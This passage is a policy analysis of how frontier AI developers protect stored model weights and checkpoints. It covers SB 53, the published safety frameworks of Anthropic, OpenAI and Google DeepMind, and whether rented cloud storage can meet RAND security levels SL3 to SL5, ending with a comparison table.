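California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The law doesn't prescribe encryption, a security level or a limit on copies, and it doesn't mention cloud storage. A developer could therefore comply with a general description, without saying who can read its checkpoints.

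SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a lab's framework states that it encrypts all checkpoints with its own keys, failing to do so could break the law. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and developers may black out details to protect trade secrets or security.

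The law's reporting rule wouldn't cover many thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but stealing weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a checkpoint, the developer might not have to report it under this rule.

Less is known about federal requirements. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's AI framework as a de facto licensing system for models. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear even which models it covered. Outsiders could not check whether it included rules about storing weights.

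Several researchers want the government to do more. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of frontier labs should be a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce SL5 and proposes a national effort to reach it. According to a separate RAND study, competition between labs raises doubts about self-regulation, but overly strict rules could limit innovation and make it hard for small companies to enter the field.

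### The labs' own commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish policies that link a model's abilities to the protection it needs, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three labs' policies differ in how much they reveal about the security of stored weights.

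Anthropic gives the most detail about its controls. Its ASL-3 safeguards include limits on outbound data and two-person approval for access to weights. They cover many of the same attackers as RAND's SL3, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. But SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic excludes insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, so ASL-3 doesn't clearly amount to SL3.

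Anthropic is also the clearest about copies at cloud providers. One of its senior security officials has said that ASL-3 covers all its cloud environments, but the company hasn't publicly explained how this works for checkpoint storage. A partner could meet Anthropic's requirement for equivalent controls and still hold the encryption keys to Anthropic's files.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level. It calls for several layers of defence, controlled access and regular outside audits, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a RAND security level or discuss checkpoints on rented storage. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is more specific, but its security standards are unpublished, so outsiders can't compare them with SL3.

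Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to tie particular capabilities to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations apply to models that reach a capability threshold, so they don't show what security level Google DeepMind has achieved.

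Google DeepMind gets most of its computing capacity from Google, so its checkpoints are probably on storage that its parent company runs. This avoids relying on a separate cloud company, but Google's storage administrators could still be insider threats. SL4 also requires physical isolation, which owning the cloud doesn't provide by itself.

All three labs rely mainly on their own staff and auditors they choose to check that they keep these promises. A full check of stored checkpoints would need evidence from several companies. An auditor would have to compare the lab's list of copies with the provider's snapshots and backups, examine the storage vendor's logins, and try to read a checkpoint from an administrator's account. None of the three labs appears to have published the results of such a check.

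### Can rented storage reach the higher levels?

Contracts and lab-held keys can arguably solve much of the problem. Client-side encryption with keys held only by the lab keeps the provider and its storage vendor from reading stored checkpoints. The contract can address the remaining risks by requiring hardware reserved for the lab, faster security updates, deletion of data and reports of break-ins.

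Renting storage can be safer for a lab with a small security team. At the lower levels, RAND advises organisations to rely on established products, because systems they build themselves are more likely to introduce new weaknesses. A provider with experienced storage engineers may make fewer mistakes than a lab that builds everything itself.

The first reason to use facilities under the lab's control is that lab-held keys don't protect the weights on the GPU servers. For SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing that withstands physical attacks, which current commercial products aren't designed to do.

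At SL4, RAND also rules out relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. A limit on outbound data has to be built into the equipment, not just promised in a contract. At SL5, the lab would also need to control who enters the building, which software runs there and whether any cable leads outside. A provider that remotely manages thousands of machines for many customers can't easily give one customer that much control.

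A lab could control a facility without owning it, by leasing a building, or a sealed part of one, and setting the rules for everyone who works there. Thiergart and colleagues consulted data-centre companies, and their draft focuses on how a facility works rather than who owns it. Owning a building wouldn't help much if the lab let its storage vendor log in from outside. SL3 looks achievable on rented storage with dedicated machines and keys held by the lab. SL4 would probably need a specially designed facility, and SL5 would need one that the lab controls almost completely.

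The table compares the documented storage arrangements with the three highest levels, SL3 to SL5. The ratings are inferences from public documents. No storage product can reach a level by itself, because the levels also cover the lab's staff, offices and GPU servers. An arrangement that fails SL3 also fails SL4 and SL5. "Unknown" means that public documents neither rule the level out nor show that anyone has reached it.

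| Arrangement | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave Distributed File Storage | Not met: tenants share machines, and network traffic isn't encrypted | Not met | Not met |
| CoreWeave AI Object Storage | Not met: machines are probably shared, and CoreWeave's software decrypts the data | Not met | Not met |
| Dedicated VAST, as CoreWeave normally sells it | Not met: VAST manages the keys and helps maintain the system | Not met | Not met |
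| Dedicated VAST with client-side encryption | Unknown: the machines and keys fit, but the rest of the network may not | Unknown: no public evidence of a separate room or hardware limits on outbound data | Not met: the storage is on CoreWeave's network |
| Lab-run storage on rented servers, with lab-held keys | Unknown: the machines and keys fit, but the rest depends on the site | Unknown: depends on the building and network | Not met on an ordinary cluster, because the provider runs the network |
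| Whatever OpenAI and Anthropic actually use for checkpoints | Unknown | Unknown | Almost certainly not met: the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 |
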